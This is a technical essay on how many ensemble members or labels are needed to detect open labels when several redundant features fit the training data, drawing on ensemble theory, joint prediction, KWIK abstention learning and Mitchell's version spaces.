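The argument looks much weaker if the ensemble only needs to contain each individual feature, rather than every combination. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives a theory in which a few members achieve this. In the paper, data is "multi-view" if several features can each identify a class, as headlights, wheels and windows can each identify a car.

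In their simplest example, there are two classes with two features each. In 80% of images both features of the correct class are present, and in the other 20% one of them is missing. Training then proceeds in two steps:

1. The network quickly picks up one feature for each class, and which one depends on its random initial weights. This is enough to classify 90% of the training images.
2. The network memorises the remaining 10% from incidental noise, because too few images are left to teach it another feature.

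A single network reaches perfect training accuracy and 90% test accuracy. Another network may learn the features the first one missed, and averaging their outputs combines what they have learned. If each member learns one of a class's two features, each with probability one half, then m members together miss one of the two with probability 2 × (1/2)^m. If the two classes are independent, five members together learn all four features with probability (15/16)², or 88%, and ten members do so with probability 99.6%.

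Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of this in real networks. Ten networks trained from different seeds relied on different parts of the same car images. They also trained networks on an eighth of the channels in an intermediate layer of an existing network, which removed many of the available features. In one case, a single network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, while an ensemble's accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%.

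The theory challenges premise 3, because an average of members can compute a function that no single member computes. But the features in the theory all indicate the same label, so a model can still recognize a car by its headlights when the wheels are out of sight. When a cow stands on sand, the animal and the ground indicate conflicting labels, and averaging the predictions does not show which is right. The equal probabilities also depend on the features being equally easy to learn, and simplicity bias suggests they often are not.

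With k equally likely features and one feature per member, we can work out how many members it takes to collect them all. Once the ensemble has j features, the next member adds a new one with probability (k − j)/k, so the average wait is k/(k − j) members. Adding up the waits gives

k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k),

which grows in proportion to k ln k when k is large. For k = 10 the total is 29 members. A 95% chance of finding all ten takes 51. If training instead drew evenly from the 1,023 ANDs of the ten features, collecting every AND would take about 7,700 members on average.

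When training picks some features much less often than others, even one rare feature can take many members to find. A feature that training picks with probability p takes 1/p members on average to appear, and an ensemble needs about 3/p members for a 95% chance of including it. Suppose one of the ten features has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each. The effective number of features is then 1.6, but collecting all ten takes about 283 members on average.

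Chen and colleagues show that if K favoured hypotheses have total probability α, then N independent draws yield at most K + N(1 − α) different hypotheses on average. If ten favourites have 99% of the probability, for example, 100 draws yield at most 11 different hypotheses on average. When Chen and colleagues let three language models make three times as many proposals on the hardest logical task, the share of hypotheses found rose by 1.8 percentage points for one model and fell for the other two.

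If p is zero, perhaps because the network never extracts the feature, no number of independent runs will find it. For features that training can reach, many runs are needed in large part because members repeat one another. If each new member had to use a feature that no earlier member had used, ten members would collect all ten features, however uneven the original probabilities were.

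## What an ensemble may be asked to cover

Ten members that each use a different feature contain every single-feature hypothesis. Whether that is enough depends on what the ensemble is for. Someone might want it to detect that the training data leave a label open, to contain the right hypothesis, to estimate what share of the hypotheses output 1 on some input, or to predict the labels of several inputs together. The argument for exponentially many members treats these as one task, but they need very different numbers of members. With ten redundant features and members from the class at the head of each column, the numbers are:

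| Task | Single features | ANDs | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree on every mixed input | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Contain the right hypothesis exactly | 10 | 1,023 | 2^1022 |
| Estimate one share with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points | 100 random draws | 100 random draws | 100 random draws |
| Show every possible labelling of ten mixed inputs | up to 10 | up to 1,023 | 1,024 |

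### Detecting that a label is open

The AND of all k features outputs 0 on every mixed input and the OR outputs 1, so these two members disagree on every mixed input. If each member instead uses a single feature, the ensemble needs k members, one for each feature, to have some disagreement on every mixed input. If m members each use a different feature, they all agree whenever those m features have the same value, regardless of the other features. This happens on 2^(k − m + 1) − 2 mixed inputs. With ten features, two such members agree on 510 of the 1,022 mixed inputs, five agree on 62, and nine agree on two.

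An ensemble of ANDs also needs k members. When just one feature is 1, the only AND that outputs 1 is that feature by itself, so the ensemble has to include each feature as its own member. The largest class needs the fewest members here because it alone contains both the AND and the OR of all the features.

The pair's disagreement doesn't show how uncertain a label is. The two members disagree in the same way about an input with nine of its ten features at 1 as they do about an input with five. Even if only two of the ten features were plausible, the pair would still flag every mixed input for a person to check.

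### Containing the right hypothesis

The same pair is nearly useless for predicting labels. If the right rule is x₁, the AND and the OR of all ten features each label 511 of the 1,022 mixed inputs correctly, which is exactly chance.

If the match must be exact, the ensemble needs one member for each hypothesis in the class. If a looser match is enough, it needs only as many members as the covering number, which is small for ANDs but still enormous for unrestricted functions. The exponential argument is therefore correct for this task, as long as nothing narrows the class and no one supplies more labels.

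### Estimating a share

Suppose we draw an ensemble of M members uniformly at random, with replacement, from the version space. If a share p of all the hypotheses in that space output 1 on some input, the share among the M members has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/M). This is largest when p = ½, where it equals 1/(2√M). The standard error is therefore at most 22 percentage points with five members, 5 points with 100 members, and 1 point with 2,500 members.

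The size of the version space does not appear in the formula, for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. Estimating many shares at once costs little more. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate for one input is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Mε²). For n inputs, the probability that any estimate is off by more than ε is at most n times that, so it is enough to have

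M = ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

members for all n estimates to be within ε with probability 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, one input takes 185 members and all 1,022 mixed inputs take 531.

The share of hypotheses that output 1 depends on the class of hypotheses counted. On an input with six of its ten features at 1, that share is 60% for single features, 6% for ANDs (63 of 1,023), and exactly half for all consistent functions. The share can be estimated only after someone decides which hypotheses to count and how much weight to give each.

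A more serious problem is that training does not sample uniformly from the version space. Take the earlier example, in which training picks one feature with probability 0.91 and each of the other nine with probability 0.01. On an input where the favoured feature is 0 and the rest are 1, nine of the ten single features output 1. Yet in 62% of ensembles of five, every member uses the favoured feature and outputs 0. Adding members makes this worse in a way, because the estimated share of features that output 1 converges to 9%, when the true share is 90%.

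Lee and colleagues saw something similar in a toy task with three inputs. Independently trained networks all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three, while networks trained to disagree spread out towards relying on individual inputs. The second group isn't a fair sample either. Training networks to disagree tends to over-represent unusual hypotheses, so it is better for finding hypotheses than for measuring how common they are.

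### Predicting several labels together

A prediction about one input is called *marginal*, and a prediction about several inputs at once is called *joint*. Two ensembles can make identical marginal predictions and quite different joint ones. The table gives the probability of each pair of labels for a cow on sand and a camel on grass, with equal weight on the members:

| Cow on sand, camel on grass | Animal and ground rules | Strict and lenient rules | All four rules |
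|---|---|---|---|
| "cow", "camel" | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| "camel", "cow" | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| "cow", "cow" | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| "camel", "camel" | 0 | ½ | ¼ |

In every column, each photograph has a probability of one half of being a cow. Suppose a person then labels the cow on sand "cow". For the camel on grass, the first ensemble now predicts "camel" with certainty, the second predicts "cow" with certainty, and the third stays at one half. If the animal rule is right, the second ensemble is certain but wrong, even though its strict and lenient rules together detect every ambiguity.

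Joint predictions also distinguish a lack of data from real disagreement about a label. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that a network rates as equally likely to be a rabbit or a duck. People may be evenly split about the drawing, or they may all agree and the network may have had too little training data. One person's label determines the next person's if everyone agrees, but doesn't help predict it if people are evenly split.

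t inputs with two possible labels each have 2^t joint labellings, and M members that each give definite labels can show at most M of them. Five members show at most five of the 1,024 labellings of ten inputs. How much this leaves out depends on how many labellings the class can produce. Ten single features can produce at most ten, so ten members would be enough to show them all. ANDs can produce as many as 1,023, for instance on the ten inputs that each have exactly one feature at 0.

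Some decisions depend on joint predictions. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two of four films to a viewer who is equally likely to be either of two types. The goal is for the viewer to enjoy at least one of the two films.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of viewer | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
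| Second type of viewer | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the best averages, but a viewer of either type has a 0.27 × 0.5 = 13.5% chance of enjoying neither. Films 1 and 2 almost certainly include one the viewer will enjoy. Wen and colleagues also prove a general guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1. If D is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) of the predicted joint distribution from the ideal one, then acting on the prediction lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). With D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. No such guarantee holds for marginal predictions. Osband and colleagues prove that a system can make nearly perfect marginal predictions and still choose no better than at random in some decision problems.

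### How many members joint prediction takes

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, tested this on randomly generated two-class problems on a plane. They trained various kinds of model on 1 to 1,000 labelled points and scored the predictions for one point and for ten points at once. Lower scores are better.

| Method | One label | Ten labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
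| Ordinary ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Slow sampling method | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The ordinary ensemble was barely better than one network, even with up to 100 members. Larger ensembles did somewhat better, but beyond ten members the gain was within the margin of error. The members differed only in their initial weights, and the four that the researchers plotted had very similar boundaries between the classes. Adding members that are nearly the same does little to improve a joint prediction.

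A *prior function* is a fixed random network whose output is added to a member's. Training adjusts the rest of the member until the sum fits the labels. Far from the labelled points, nothing corrects the random part, so the members continue to differ there. Adding prior functions cut the joint score by about a quarter without changing the marginal one. However, the researchers drew them from the same process that generated the problems, which nobody can do with real data. The slow sampling method comes closest to fair draws because, in the limit, it picks networks in proportion to how plausible the data make them. But it needed orders of magnitude more computation than the competing methods.

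Results for ordinary ensembles were more encouraging on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Osband and colleagues trained 100 image networks from separate random starts, combined them into ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, and found that joint predictions improved with size. They note that ensembles used in practice often have ten members or fewer because larger ones require more computation.

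Their alternative, the *epinet*, is a small network attached to one large trained network. It takes a random list of 30 numbers as an extra input, and each list gives a different set of predictions, so the number of available hypotheses is unlimited. It made better joint predictions than the ensemble of 100, with fewer weights in total than two of the ensemble's members. Representing more functions therefore doesn't have to take more weights. But the trainable part of the epinet reads the last internal layer of the large network, whose weights are frozen, so like the heads that Lee and colleagues train, it can't learn to use a feature that the shared network does not extract.

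Prior functions matter for the epinet as well. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) explains that, for this family of models, the usual training loss only reduces uncertainty near the training data. Variety away from that data has to come from something else, such as a prior function.

None of these experiments used redundant features. If an ensemble handles such features badly, a test of joint predictions could easily miss it. Suppose there are ten features and any function of them is possible, so that a label for one kind of mixed input gives no information about another kind. Ten mixed inputs chosen at random include a repeated kind only 4.3% of the time. In the other 95.7% of tests, a model that never learns from labels and treats each one as an independent coin toss does as well as possible.

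Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, found the same difficulty in logistic regression, a standard statistical model. With five or more input dimensions, even 10,000 random test inputs at once did not separate the ideal predictor from a coin-tossing one by a factor of two. They therefore pick two inputs at random and draw all ten test inputs from that pair, which guarantees repeats and easily separates the two predictors. Repeating a single input would not be enough, because a model that ignored its input and predicted that all labels would match could get a perfect score. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a test on pairs can still miss failures that involve many inputs.

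### How many labels identify one hypothesis

An ensemble needs to hold fewer hypotheses at once if a person can supply labels. Identifying one of k single features takes about log₂ k well-chosen labels. With four features, the inputs 0011 and 0101 are enough:

| Label of 0011 | Label of 0101 | Right feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x₁ |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ |
| 1 | 0 | x₃ |
| 1 | 1 | x₄ |

An AND takes k labels, and an unrestricted function takes 2^k − 2. With ten features, the three figures are again 4, 10 and 1,022.

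These figures hold only if someone can find or make the chosen inputs. Random inputs work well for single features. Each label rules out about half of the wrong features, so after eight random labels the chance that any of nine wrong ones remains is under 4%. ANDs need far more random labels. If the right rule is the AND of all ten features, the only input that rules out the AND of the first nine is the one where only the tenth feature is 0. The same is true whichever feature is left out, so ten specific inputs are needed. Drawing mixed inputs at random until all ten have appeared takes about 3,000 labels on average.

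The same example shows that distinguishing a small number of hypotheses can take many labels. The AND of all ten features and the ten ANDs that each leave out one feature make 11 hypotheses. An ideal set of questions could identify the correct one with four labels. But here each input separates at most one hypothesis from the rest, so the worst case takes ten.

### Choosing among trained members

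Once an ensemble exists, the labels only have to identify its best member. Lee and colleagues prove a bound for this that depends on the number of members N and on Δ, the difference in error rate between the best member and the second best. With m randomly chosen labelled inputs, the argument runs as follows:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error of any one member is off by more than Δ/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mΔ²/2).
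2. The probability that this happens to at least one of the N members is at most N times as large.
3. If it happens to none of them, the best member still has the lowest measured error.
4. Setting the probability in step 2 equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ².

| Members | Labels for Δ = 0.5 | Labels for Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 877 |
| 10 | 48 | 1,199 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 2,120 |

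These are the numbers of labels needed for a 95% chance of choosing the best member. Going from two members to 1,000 multiplies the number by only 2.4, while reducing the gap Δ from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies it by 25. The bound is infinite when two members tie for best, even though either would be an acceptable choice. Defining Δ as the loss in accuracy that a user will accept avoids this problem, and the proof stays almost the same.

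The bound is for random inputs, and far fewer labels can be enough if the inputs are ones on which the members disagree. On images that pair a handwritten digit with a car or truck, Lee and colleagues needed one label on such an input to pick the better of two members, compared with about 32 labels on random inputs.

However, selection cannot make up for a hypothesis that no ensemble member has learned. Lee and colleagues also trained ensembles on pictures of birds in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. With the same selection step, an ensemble of two ordinary members reached 36.0%, while an ensemble of two members trained to disagree reached 82.4%.

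### Learners that must be right or abstain

The KWIK framework makes the relation between hypotheses and labels exact. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines it for inputs that an adversary chooses one at a time. For each input, the learner must either answer correctly or abstain, and it sees the true label only if it abstains. A single wrong answer counts as failure. When outputs are numbers, an answer is correct if it falls within a set distance of the true value, and a learner that uses noisy labels may fail with some small probability. The aim is to limit the total number of abstentions.

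They use a route-finding program to show why a learner needs to know which costs its data has determined. After one trip along a route that costs 13, the program might naturally guess that the two other routes cost 14, which fits everything it has seen. It would then always take the first route, even though one of the others costs 12. A learner that could tell which costs its data had determined would try the route whose cost was still unknown.

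For finite classes, Li and colleagues give two simple methods:

- *Memorisation* abstains the first time each input appears and remembers its label, so it abstains at most once per possible input.
- *Enumeration* answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Each abstention rules out at least one of them, so a class of H hypotheses leads to at most H − 1 abstentions.

Whether enumeration or memorisation is better depends on the problem. In one of their examples, a bar's regulars include one instigator and one peacemaker, and a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is present without the peacemaker. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups but only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration abstains at most 89 times, while memorisation may abstain up to 1,024 times.

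With the redundant features, a learner that is not allowed to make mistakes may have to abstain on all 1,022 mixed inputs. Suppose the right rule is the AND of all ten features, and an adversary presents the mixed inputs in order, starting with those that have the fewest 1s. For each input, the AND of exactly the features that are 1 fits every earlier label and outputs 1, while the right rule outputs 0, so the learner has to abstain. A learner that may guess can instead answer 0 whenever it is unsure. It is then wrong only when the true label is 1, and each such mistake rules out at least one feature that the AND might have included. At least one feature always remains, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, whichever AND is right.

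Going with the majority of the remaining hypotheses works for any finite class. As *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) explains, every mistake then removes at least half of them, so the number of mistakes is at most log₂ H. The worst cases for ten features are:

| | Single features | ANDs | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, if the learner chooses the inputs | 4 | 10 | 1,022 |
| Limit on mistakes, if it follows the majority | 3 | 9 | 1,022 |
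| Abstentions, if it may never be wrong | 9 | 1,022 | 1,022 |

Allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions. The learner answers with the majority if fewer than √H hypotheses differ from it, and abstains otherwise. Each such abstention removes at least √H hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most √H times under this rule. If a majority answer is wrong, fewer than √H hypotheses remain, and enumeration can finish with fewer than √H further abstentions. The total is at most 2√H, which for the ANDs of ten features is 63, down from 1,022. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives the general limit for m allowed mistakes as (m + 1) × H^(1/(m + 1)), which comes to 30 abstentions for two mistakes and 19 for four.

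An adversary that chooses every input is a harsh assumption for most uses. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study a milder case in which most inputs come at random from a fixed distribution and an adversary inserts the rest. The learner sees the correct label after every round but isn't told which inputs were inserted. Its error is the number of mistakes it makes plus the number of times it abstains on a random input. Earlier work had shown that a learner that knows the distribution can keep its expected error to the order of log T over T rounds. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge the expected error can be at least of the order of √T, even for some very simple classes. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of T is about 14, so knowing the distribution can matter a great deal to a system that has to decide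 when to ask.

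## When two or a few boundary hypotheses are enough

Enumeration lists all the remaining hypotheses and gives an answer only when they agree. With 20 redundant features, the list includes more than a million ANDs alone. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) introduced a method that keeps track of the version space, the set of all consistent hypotheses, by storing only the hypotheses at its two edges. The paper applied the method to Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectra.

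Ordering the hypotheses by generality defines the edges. One hypothesis is more general than another if it outputs 1 wherever the other does and on at least one other input. For the cows and camels, the animal rule is more general than the strict rule and less general than the lenient one. Neither the animal rule nor the ground rule is more general than the other, because each classifies as a cow some photograph that the other classifies as a camel.

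A consistent hypothesis belongs to the *specific boundary* S if no other consistent hypothesis is more specific, and to the *general boundary* G if none is more general. The members of S and G are the *extreme hypotheses*. If all four cow rules are allowed, S contains only the strict rule and G only the lenient one. If only ANDs are allowed, the lenient rule is unavailable, so G contains the animal rule and the ground rule.

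In a finite class, a hypothesis fits the data exactly when it lies between some member of S and some member of G, or belongs to one of these sets. A hypothesis at or above a member of S outputs 1 on every example labeled 1, because that member does. Similarly, a hypothesis at or below a member of G outputs 0 on every example labeled 0. A hypothesis that meets both conditions therefore fits all the data. Conversely, we can start from any consistent hypothesis and keep moving to a more specific consistent one. Because the class is finite, this must stop, and it stops at a member of S. Moving to more general consistent hypotheses leads to a member of G in the same way.

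### Updating the boundaries

Mitchell's algorithm, called candidate elimination, begins with S containing the hypothesis that always outputs 0 and G the one that always outputs 1. It then takes the examples one at a time:

- After a positive example, it removes any member of G that outputs 0 on it, and makes each member of S just general enough to output 1.
- After a negative example, it removes any member of S that outputs 1 on it, and makes each member of G just specific enough to output 0. If there are several ways to do this, it keeps all those that still lie above a member of S.

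After each step it also discards any hypothesis that is no longer extreme.

Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* uses the algorithm to learn on which days Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes describe a day. The sky has three possible values and the others have two each, which makes 96 kinds of day. A rule is an AND of required values, and there are 973 different rules.

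| Day | Enjoyed? | S afterwards | G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, warm air, normal humidity, strong wind, warm water, steady forecast | yes | all six values required | every day |
| The same, but with high humidity | yes | sunny, warm air, strong wind, warm water and steady forecast | every day |
| Rainy, cold air, high humidity, strong wind, warm water, changing forecast | no | no change | "sunny", "warm air", "steady forecast" |
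| Sunny, warm air, high humidity, strong wind, cool water, changing forecast | yes | sunny, warm air and strong wind | "sunny", "warm air" |

Requiring normal humidity would also exclude the third day, but it would wrongly exclude the second day too. S lets the algorithm reject this requirement without rechecking the second day, because S no longer restricts humidity.

Six rules fit all four days: "sunny", "warm air", the three ANDs that pair up sunny, warm air and strong wind, and the AND of all three. The algorithm stores only the AND of all three, which is the one member of S, and "sunny" and "warm air", which are the two members of G. A new day that matches the rule in S matches all six rules, and a day that matches neither rule in G matches none of the six. Of the 96 kinds of day, 8 match all six rules, 32 match none, and the other 56 match only some, so their classification is open.

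No two of the rules would flag all 56. Only "sunny" accepts a sunny, cold day with light wind, and only "warm air" accepts a rainy, warm day with light wind, so an ensemble needs both rules. But they both accept a sunny, warm day with light wind, which some of the other rules reject, so the ensemble needs a third member to flag that day.

These answers are reliable only if the labels are correct and the class contains the right rule. A wrong label on the second day would permanently eliminate the right rule. If Aldo likes sunny and cloudy days but not rainy ones, no AND can express this, and no rule fits three examples that differ only in the sky. An empty version space is a clear warning, but it may come only after many wrong answers.

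### A condition for two members

Aldo's case needs three members because G has two. Two members are always enough if the class is *closed* under AND and OR, meaning that for any two functions f and g in the class, the class also contains the function that outputs 1 where both do and the function that outputs 1 where at least one does. Suppose the class is closed in this way, there are finitely many possible inputs, and at least one function in the class fits the data.

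1. If f and g both fit the data, they give the same correct label on every training input. Their AND and their OR give that label too, so both fit the data.
2. There are only finitely many consistent hypotheses, so we can apply step 1 repeatedly. The AND of all of them is therefore a consistent hypothesis in the class, and so is the OR of all of them. Call these the least and the greatest.
3. Suppose that two consistent hypotheses disagree on some input. One outputs 0 there, so the least does too. The other outputs 1, so the greatest does too. The least and the greatest therefore disagree on that input.
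4. If the least and the greatest disagree on an input, it is in the disagreement region by definition, since both fit the data.

So the pair flags every input whose label is open and no others. For example, let the hypotheses be rules of the form "the temperature is at least t", with t a whole number of degrees. The AND of two such rules is the one with the higher threshold and the OR is the one with the lower, so the class is closed. If the data say that 10 degrees is too cold and 20 degrees is warm enough, ten thresholds fit, from 11 to 20. The rules with thresholds of 11 and 20 disagree on every temperature from 11 to 19, which are exactly the open ones. (If t could be any real number, there would be no greatest rule, because a threshold could come ever closer to 10 without reaching it.)

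Monotone functions are closed as well. If changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns off f or g, it can't turn off their AND or their OR. We can read the two extremes directly off the data:

- The least monotone function outputs 1 on an input if the input has a 1 everywhere that some positive example does.
- The greatest outputs 0 on an input if the input has a 0 everywhere that some negative example does.

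With k redundant features and no other labels, the two boundary hypotheses are the AND and the OR of all k features, which disagree on every mixed input. The restriction to monotone functions therefore can't determine the label of any mixed input until a person labels one of them. For example, suppose the features are animal, ground and sky, and a person labels a cow on sand under a clear sky (100) as "cow". Before that label, all six mixed inputs were open.

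| Class | Consistent hypotheses before | After | Inputs still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| ANDs | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Monotone functions | 18 | 5 | 3 |
| All functions | 64 | 32 | 5 |

For monotone functions, the label also determines the outputs for 110 and 101, since adding evidence for a cow cannot change the answer from "cow" to "camel". The least function is then the animal rule, and the greatest is still the OR.

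The class of all functions is closed too, so two members are again enough, but they don't help classify new inputs. The least function outputs 1 only on the positive examples, and the greatest outputs 0 only on the negative ones, so they disagree on every unlabeled input. Mitchell adds that a vote among all the consistent functions doesn't help either. For every consistent function that outputs 1 on an unseen input, another differs from it only on that input, so the vote always splits evenly. Mitchell concludes that a learner that assumes nothing about the right rule "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances."

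Closure under AND and OR is sufficient for a small ensemble to flag every mixed input, but it is not necessary. When k = 2, the animal rule and the ground rule together flag both mixed inputs, although the class of single features contains neither their AND nor their OR. Weighted votes are not closed either, since (x₁ AND x₂) and (x₃ AND x₄) are weighted votes but their OR is not. Still, the AND and the OR of all k redundant features are weighted votes, and together they flag every mixed input.

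### Pairs of features and 1,024 members

The class of ANDs is closed under AND, so S never has more than one member. But it is not closed under OR, so G can grow exponentially with the number of examples. Haussler published this result in 1988 and recalls it in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (1989).

Suppose a machine has n parts, with two sensors on each part. A sensor reads 1 if its part seems to be working, and the label is 1 if the machine runs. The data contain one positive example, in which all 2n sensors read 1. They also contain n negative examples, one for each part, in which both sensors on that part read 0 and the rest read 1. No single sensor predicts every label, so the sensors are not redundant features in the strict sense. But the two sensors on a part always match, so we cannot tell from the data which of them matters.

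An AND fits these data under the following conditions:

1. Every AND outputs 1 on the positive example, so that example excludes nothing.
2. Each negative example has only two 0s, both in the same pair. An AND outputs 0 on it only if it uses at least one feature from that pair.
3. A consistent AND therefore uses the first feature, the second or both from every pair. With three choices for each of n pairs, there are 3^n consistent ANDs.
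4. The most general ones use exactly one feature from each pair, so G has 2^n members. S contains only the AND of all 2n features.

Now take a new input that has exactly one 1 in each pair. An AND outputs 1 on it only if it uses none of the features that are 0. A consistent AND also needs a feature from every pair, so it must use exactly the n features that are 1. One consistent AND therefore accepts the input and all the others reject it. With two pairs, there are four inputs of this kind:

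| First pair | Second pair | The only consistent AND that outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | x₁ AND x₃ |
| 10 | 01 | x₁ AND x₄ |
| 01 | 10 | x₂ AND x₃ |
| 01 | 01 | x₂ AND x₄ |

The label of each of these inputs is open, but an ensemble of ANDs can show this only if it contains the one AND that accepts the input. There are 2^n such inputs and each needs a different AND, so the ensemble needs at least 2^n members. The 2^n members of G are enough, because on any input with an open label, one of them uses a 1 from every pair and accepts, while another uses at least one 0 and rejects.

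| Pairs | Features | Training examples | Consistent ANDs | Members needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 243 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 | 59,049 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | 21 | 3,486,784,401 | 1,048,576 |

An ensemble needs many members even if it may miss some open inputs. An input is open if it has at least one 1 in every pair but is not all 1s, so ten pairs give 3^10 − 1 = 59,048 open inputs. A consistent AND accepts at most 1,023 of these, and an ensemble cannot flag an input that none of its members accepts, so ten members can flag at most 17% of the open inputs. Flagging 90% on average takes about 340 members chosen at random from G.

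A preference for simple rules doesn't narrow the choice either, since all 1,024 members of G use ten features. However, a single member, the AND of all 20 features, is enough to recognise a certain "yes", because whenever it outputs 1, so does every other consistent AND. The other members are needed only to recognise a certain "no".

### Testing an input by refitting

Instead of storing the 1,024 members, we can use the training data directly. To find out whether the label of a new input is open, we add the input to the training data with the label 1 and check whether any hypothesis in the class still fits. Then we repeat this with the label 0. If both versions can be fitted, the label is open. If only one can, the label in that version is correct, provided that the class contains the right rule.

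For ANDs, this takes only a simple procedure, which Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, calls the naive algorithm:

1. Find the features that are 1 in every positive example, and take the AND of all of them.
2. Check whether this AND outputs 1 on any negative example. If not, it fits the data.
3. If it does, no AND fits. Any AND that accepts all the positive examples can use only features from step 1, so it would also output 1 on that negative example.

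Suppose one sensor on the first part reads 0 and the other 19 read 1. If the part is labeled 1, step 1 leaves an AND of those 19 features. This AND still includes a feature from every pair, so it rejects all ten negative examples and fits. If the part is labeled 0, the AND of all 20 features fits. Both labels are therefore consistent with the examples.

Now suppose that both sensors on the third part and one on the fifth read 0. If we assume the label is 1, step 1 leaves 17 features, none from the third pair. Their AND outputs 1 on the negative example for the third part, so no AND fits with that label, and the label must be 0. In general, the label 1 is possible exactly when no pair has two 0s, which we can check in one pass over the pairs. Even the general procedure uses at most 12 examples of 20 features each.

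Any AND that fits the data is enough for the test, even if it isn't the shortest. This matters because Haussler proved that finding the shortest AND that fits is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly when there are many features.

*Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1992) used a partly similar idea. It kept S but replaced G with a list of the negative examples. For the ten pairs, this means storing one AND and ten examples instead of 1,025 ANDs. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 1997) dropped S as well and worked directly on the training data. *Version spaces and the consistency problem* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 2004) proved that efficient reasoning with version spaces is possible if and only if there is an efficient method for deciding whether some hypothesis in the class fits a given set of examples. Such a method exists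 for several classes whose boundaries can be very large, including halfspaces, the weighted votes described earlier.

For other classes, it is hard to decide whether any hypothesis fits the data. Haussler's 1989 paper considers scenes that contain two objects, with rules such as "one object is red and the other is large". Either object in a scene can match either part of the rule, so positive examples also leave choices open, and both S and G can grow exponentially. Haussler proved that deciding whether any such rule fits is NP-complete. For deep networks the test is even less conclusive, because a failed training run does not prove that no setting of the weights fits the data, and a large network can often fit either label by memorising the new input.

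Refitting also requires the learner to keep its data, which can take a lot of memory. Suppose there are ten features and the all-1 input is a positive example. Of the other inputs, 252 have exactly five 1s, and any subset of these could have appeared as negative examples. The AND of the five features that are 1 in one of these inputs rejects the other 251, so the input can still have the label 1 exactly when it was not a negative example. A learner that always answers correctly must therefore remember which of the 252 it has seen, and this takes 252 bits however it stores them. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) counts all the memory states needed in a problem of this kind. The count is a Dedekind number minus 1, which is 7,580 for five features.

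### Widening the class

The second way out is to allow more hypotheses. If we let the machine's rule be any monotone function, there are many more consistent hypotheses than the 59,049 ANDs, but the class is closed, so two members are enough. The least is the AND of all 20 features. The greatest outputs 0 only when some pair has two 0s, so it is

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄) AND … AND (x₁₉ OR x₂₀).

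These two disagree on every input with at least one 1 in each pair, except the all-1s input. Those are exactly the 59,048 inputs that were open for ANDs, so here an ensemble from the larger class needs 1,022 fewer members and raises no false alarms.

The greatest function is also the OR of all 1,024 members of G. Written that way, its formula would be very long, but the version above uses each feature only once. The total size of an ensemble therefore depends on both the number of members and how compactly each member can express its function.

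In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) widened a class in this way for programs that plan sequences of actions. Such a program needs a description of when each action is possible, which takes the form of an AND of conditions. Their algorithm learns the conditions from records of actions that succeeded or failed. For each action, S always consists of a single AND, while G may contain many. A cautious model allows an action only when S does, so its plans always work, but it misses some that would have worked. An optimistic model allows an action whenever any member of G does. A single AND generally cannot express this, so Aineto and Scala allowed ORs of ANDs. They proved that the resulting model allows an action only when at least one consistent AND would. In tests on four kinds of planning problem, the optimistic model generally did better with few examples, and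 the cautious one overtook it as the number of examples grew.

Widening the class of rules can lead a system to ask unnecessary questions. Suppose that the training data contain a cow on grass under a clear sky (110), a cow on sand under a cloudy sky (101), and a camel with all three features at 0. The only AND that fits is the animal rule, so every label is determined. But ten monotone functions fit, and they disagree on four labels, including that of a cow on sand under a clear sky. If the right rule is an AND, a system that used the wider class would ask a person about four kinds of photograph when it didn't need to.

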